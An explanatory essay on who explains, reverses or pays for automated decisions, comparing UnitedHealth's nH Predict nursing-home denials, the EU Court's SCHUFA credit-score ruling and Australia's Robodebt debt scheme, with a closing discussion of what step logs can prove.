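Suppose the furniture importer is honest, but the bank refuses it an account because the system attached another firm's register entry to the file and the analyst didn't notice. The importer's owners may ask the bank for its reasons, the account, and the cost of a shipment they couldn't pay for. A log that identifies the wrong entry helps explain the refusal, but it doesn't get them the account or the money.

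An organisation can explain a decision, reverse it or be liable for it without doing the other two. Explaining a decision means giving the grounds for it, reversing it means replacing it with a different one, and being liable for it means having a legal duty to compensate the people it harmed or accept some other penalty. If the law leaves the bank free to choose its business customers, the bank might explain its mistake in full and owe the importer nothing. It could also open the account without ever finding out what went wrong, or pay the owners to drop a lawsuit without admitting anything.

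### nH Predict and nursing-home cover

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and Medicare Advantage is its privately run alternative. After a hospital stay, many patients need rehabilitation in a nursing home, and their insurer decides how long to pay for it. Several insurers have given this work to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024.

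naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, finds similar patients in a database of six million and estimates what care a new patient will need and when she can leave. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023, in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. One patient, Frances Walter, was 85 and had a shattered shoulder. The tool estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes from that time describe severe pain and record that she couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help.

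A doctor was involved in that decision. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate to argue that Walter no longer qualified for cover. More than a year later, after Walter had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records. But naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the tool projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Online Journalism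 Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for a journalism prize, adds that employees risked dismissal if they didn't stay close to the estimates.

Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with an estimated stay of 20 days. If the company counts their stays together, the estimate is 400 days and a 1% target gives her a margin of four days. If one patient needs ten extra days, the others have to leave a total of six days early for her to meet the target. If the company instead applied the target to each patient, her margin on a 20-day stay would be less than five hours.

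#### The companies' defence

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that a patient still needs the nursing home refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The companies maintain that these doctors review each patient individually under Medicare's criteria and don't rely on nH Predict. They say the tool helps families and staff plan for discharge.

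Both accounts could be partly true. The companies also acknowledge that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The estimate may therefore affect when a doctor makes a decision, even if the doctor never sees it. More frequent reviews also create more chances for a mistake. If a doctor wrongly ends cover in 5% of reviews, and the reviews are independent, a patient who is reviewed four times has a 19% chance of wrongly losing her cover.

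The defence is harder to reconcile with the reported behaviour of some doctors. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, STAT found that physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that patients needed more time. STAT's evidence came from internal documents and staff, whereas the companies rely on sworn statements by their managers. No court has yet decided which account is right.

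*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after hospital discharge rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures cover requests for advance approval, not decisions to end care that has already begun. The company was also introducing several kinds of automation, so the figures can't isolate the effect of nH Predict. Still, the refusal rate more than doubled while the company's contracts continued to assign the decisions to people.

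#### Winning an appeal

Families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged that the tool had a 90% error rate, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. That rate is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, patients appeal about 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so those 18 reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. The companies dispute the allegations.

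Appeals may be more common than that. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together refused 3.2 million requests in 2023 and that about 12% of those refusals were appealed. More than 80% of the appeals succeeded, but about 2.8 million refusals stood uncontested.

A patient who wins an appeal may not stay covered. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare issues a new denial soon after a patient overturns the last one, and that it pays the few claims that reach the final stages. If so, a patient can win repeatedly without getting a ruling on how the company makes its decisions. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes a December 2022 meeting where a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal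 and which of those appeals would succeed. The company could use such predictions to correct bad denials early, or to find the ones that nobody would contest.

#### What the lawsuit can decide

Patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge let the case proceed anyway, because the alleged cycle of denials would make further appeals futile. But he dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those matters. The two surviving claims concern the insurance contract.

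The main question is therefore whether UnitedHealthcare kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company could lose even if nH Predict's estimates were excellent. If its doctors really made every decision, it could win even though many of those decisions were bad. An organisation that buys such a system and promises human review can be sued over that promise.

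Nobody has been found liable so far. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies liability and notes that the court hasn't certified the case as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and has since died.

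### A credit score that counts as the decision

In the American case, one group of companies ran the tool, employed the reviewers and wrote the contract. Responsibility is harder to trace when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders, who decide on the loans. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the EU Court of Justice considered a complaint from a woman whose loan application a lender had rejected after receiving information from SCHUFA.

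She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court.

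Under SCHUFA's interpretation of the law, the loan applicant might never have received an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender that made the decision probably couldn't have explained the score. The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

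The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The lenders' habit of following the score was enough; the case involved no staff target or deadline. But the Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and staff can agree with a score without relying on it. If a lender refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff might have refused most of them anyway because of their debts. A lender could test this by giving its staff copies of old files with only the score changed. If the refusals follow the score, the score in effect determines the decision.

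The ruling made SCHUFA answerable for its scores wherever lenders rely on them this heavily. It didn't decide whether the woman deserved the loan, order the lender to reconsider or award her any money. The Wiesbaden court still had to settle her complaint, including whether German law contained a valid exception for such scores.

The Court's interpretation still stands in late 2026. In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court also set out what a company has to explain about an automated score. SCHUFA announced a simpler score that year, based on 12 criteria, so that people could understand how their result was calculated. These changes improve people's access to explanations, but someone who wants compensation for a wrongly refused loan still has to prove a breach of the law and the harm it caused.

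### Robodebt, where the software raised the debts

SCHUFA's customers could ignore its scores, but in Australia the government let software act on its own calculations in a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, published its *Report* in July 2023.

The Department of Human Services looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported with their tax records. Before the automated scheme, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, the department wrote to the recipient instead and typically allowed 21 days for a reply. People often had to find payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't supply better figures, the software divided their annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the averages.

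Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reported that she had no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rate), the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, although she owes nothing.

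This error affected anyone with irregular earnings, which are common among people who need benefits for part of a year. The law based payments on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. But the government expected to save more than a billion dollars, and the new system could start about as many reviews in a week as the department had done by hand in a year, about 20,000.

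Removing the staff took away people who might have noticed that a debt made no sense, but it wasn't the only cause of the wrong debts. In the scheme's first stage, from July 2015, staff handled cases themselves and also used averages. A reviewer who follows an unlawful formula reaches the same wrong figure as the software.

#### Reversals that left the scheme running

People could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that the department couldn't establish a debt from averages alone. The department didn't appeal his decision to a higher authority, and it didn't change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn of them.

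Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, but the department recalculated her debt and dropped it, leaving the court no debt to rule on. The alleged practice of paying late appeals in the American case would have a similar effect. An organisation can reverse every decision that somebody seriously contests and keep making the same mistake with everyone else. The government conceded only in November 2019, when it consented to a Federal Court declaration that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful.

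The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. A refund can't reverse that kind of harm, so being able to correct a decision later is a poor reason not to check it beforehand.

#### Who paid

The government bore most of the financial liability. When Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government agreed to cancel or refund the debts and pay a further A$112 million, without admitting liability. The Royal Commission later published evidence of what officials had known, which the claimants used to reopen the case. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

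Individuals have faced fewer consequences. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when Cabinet approved the scheme, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but it could no longer discipline those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after an inspector criticised how it was made. Nobody had been prosecuted over the scheme by the time of the second settlement.

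### Comparing the three cases

| | nH Predict | SCHUFA | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Execution authority** | naviHealth's doctors, by the companies' account | The lender | The department's software, unless the person supplied better figures |
| **Real influence** | Disputed; the tool helps set review dates, and staff reportedly had to stay within 1% of its estimates | Strong; a low score nearly always led to refusal | Complete wherever the software used averages |
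| **Available grounds** | A lawyer for patients often found the tool's report only after filing a complaint; naviHealth says it routinely shares the findings | The score and an outline of the method, but not the weights | An annual income figure that the person had to disprove |
| **Route of appeal** | Four levels of Medicare appeal, then the courts | The data protection authority, then an administrative court | Review by the department, then a tribunal and the courts |
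| **Outcome by late 2026** | No ruling on liability; trial-ready date in December 2027 | The score can itself be the decision; the EU Court awarded no compensation | Unlawful; refunds and two settlements, but few penalties for individuals |

nH Predict and SCHUFA's score are both nominally A1 systems, which advise while somebody else decides. Robodebt was an A3 system, since the department had given the software standing permission to raise debts. This made it easier to hold someone responsible in Australia, because the government couldn't claim that an official had weighed each case. The American plaintiffs have to prove that the doctor who signed a denial didn't really make the decision. Adding a reviewer may therefore make an organisation's decisions harder to challenge, even if the reviewer catches no errors.

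### What a step record can prove

A written procedure and a step record can help settle such disputes. In the importer's case, the log might show that the system attached the wrong register entry at 14:02, that the analyst opened the file at 14:05 and that she refused the application at 14:09. The bank can then see who acted, what was on the screen and where the mistake entered the file. With that information, it can correct the refusal and perhaps find other customers with the same problem.

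A log can't show that a reviewer weighed the evidence before approving an importer's file, though it can sometimes show that she didn't, for example if she approved the file before the sanctions search had finished. If the file was open for 20 minutes, she may have been reading it or doing something else. A written reason is better evidence if it refers to something specific about the importer. A sentence that appears in 200 other files doesn't show that she considered this one, because she could have pasted it.

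A reference to the system's output also doesn't establish how much the output influenced the decision. The naviHealth medical director's note about Frances Walter shows that the director knew the estimate, but a doctor could cite an estimate and still reach an independent judgement. Omitting the estimate from the note wouldn't have proved that it had no effect.

Patterns across many records are more informative. The court could compare the dates when naviHealth's clients stopped paying with the dates nH Predict had estimated. If payments usually stopped within a day of the estimate, that would support the plaintiffs, though accurate estimates or reviews scheduled for those dates could produce the same pattern. naviHealth could test its defence by hiding the estimates from a random group of coordinators. If their patients stayed as long as other coordinators' patients, the tool probably has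 little influence.

#### When everyone follows a faulty procedure

Robodebt shows how much harm a mistake in the procedure can do. The software repeated the mistake hundreds of thousands of times. For the woman with the A$2,600 debt, a perfect record of the steps would show only that the department had followed every one.

An organisation should therefore record the reason for each rule, what its lawyers advised, and what tests the rule passed. The Royal Commission recommended that the government make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. An expert who saw the averaging rule could have found the problem without opening anyone's file.

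The American court was similarly interested in how the company set up its system. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about what nH Predict was for, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much the company expected to save. It also covers the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who made recommendations, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. The court didn't require the source code, or the data and medical guidelines behind the tool. For a claim about a broken promise, the company's intentions and incentives matter more than how the model calculates a number of days.

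The order covers documents going back to January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealthcare began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. A bank that expects to defend its decisions should keep old versions of its procedure and some record of how its analysts decided before it adopted the system. If it buys its risk scores from another company, it also needs a contract that gives it access to the reasons for each score. Otherwise, like the lender in the SCHUFA case, it may be unable to explain the score, the most important step in the decision, even with a complete record of its own steps.

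Step records can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The importer's log includes the analyst who refused the application but not the manager who gave her 30 files that day, so she could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The bank can reduce this risk by recording her workload, targets and the time she had for each file alongside her decision. A court could then see whether she had ignored a warning or never had a realistic chance to check it.
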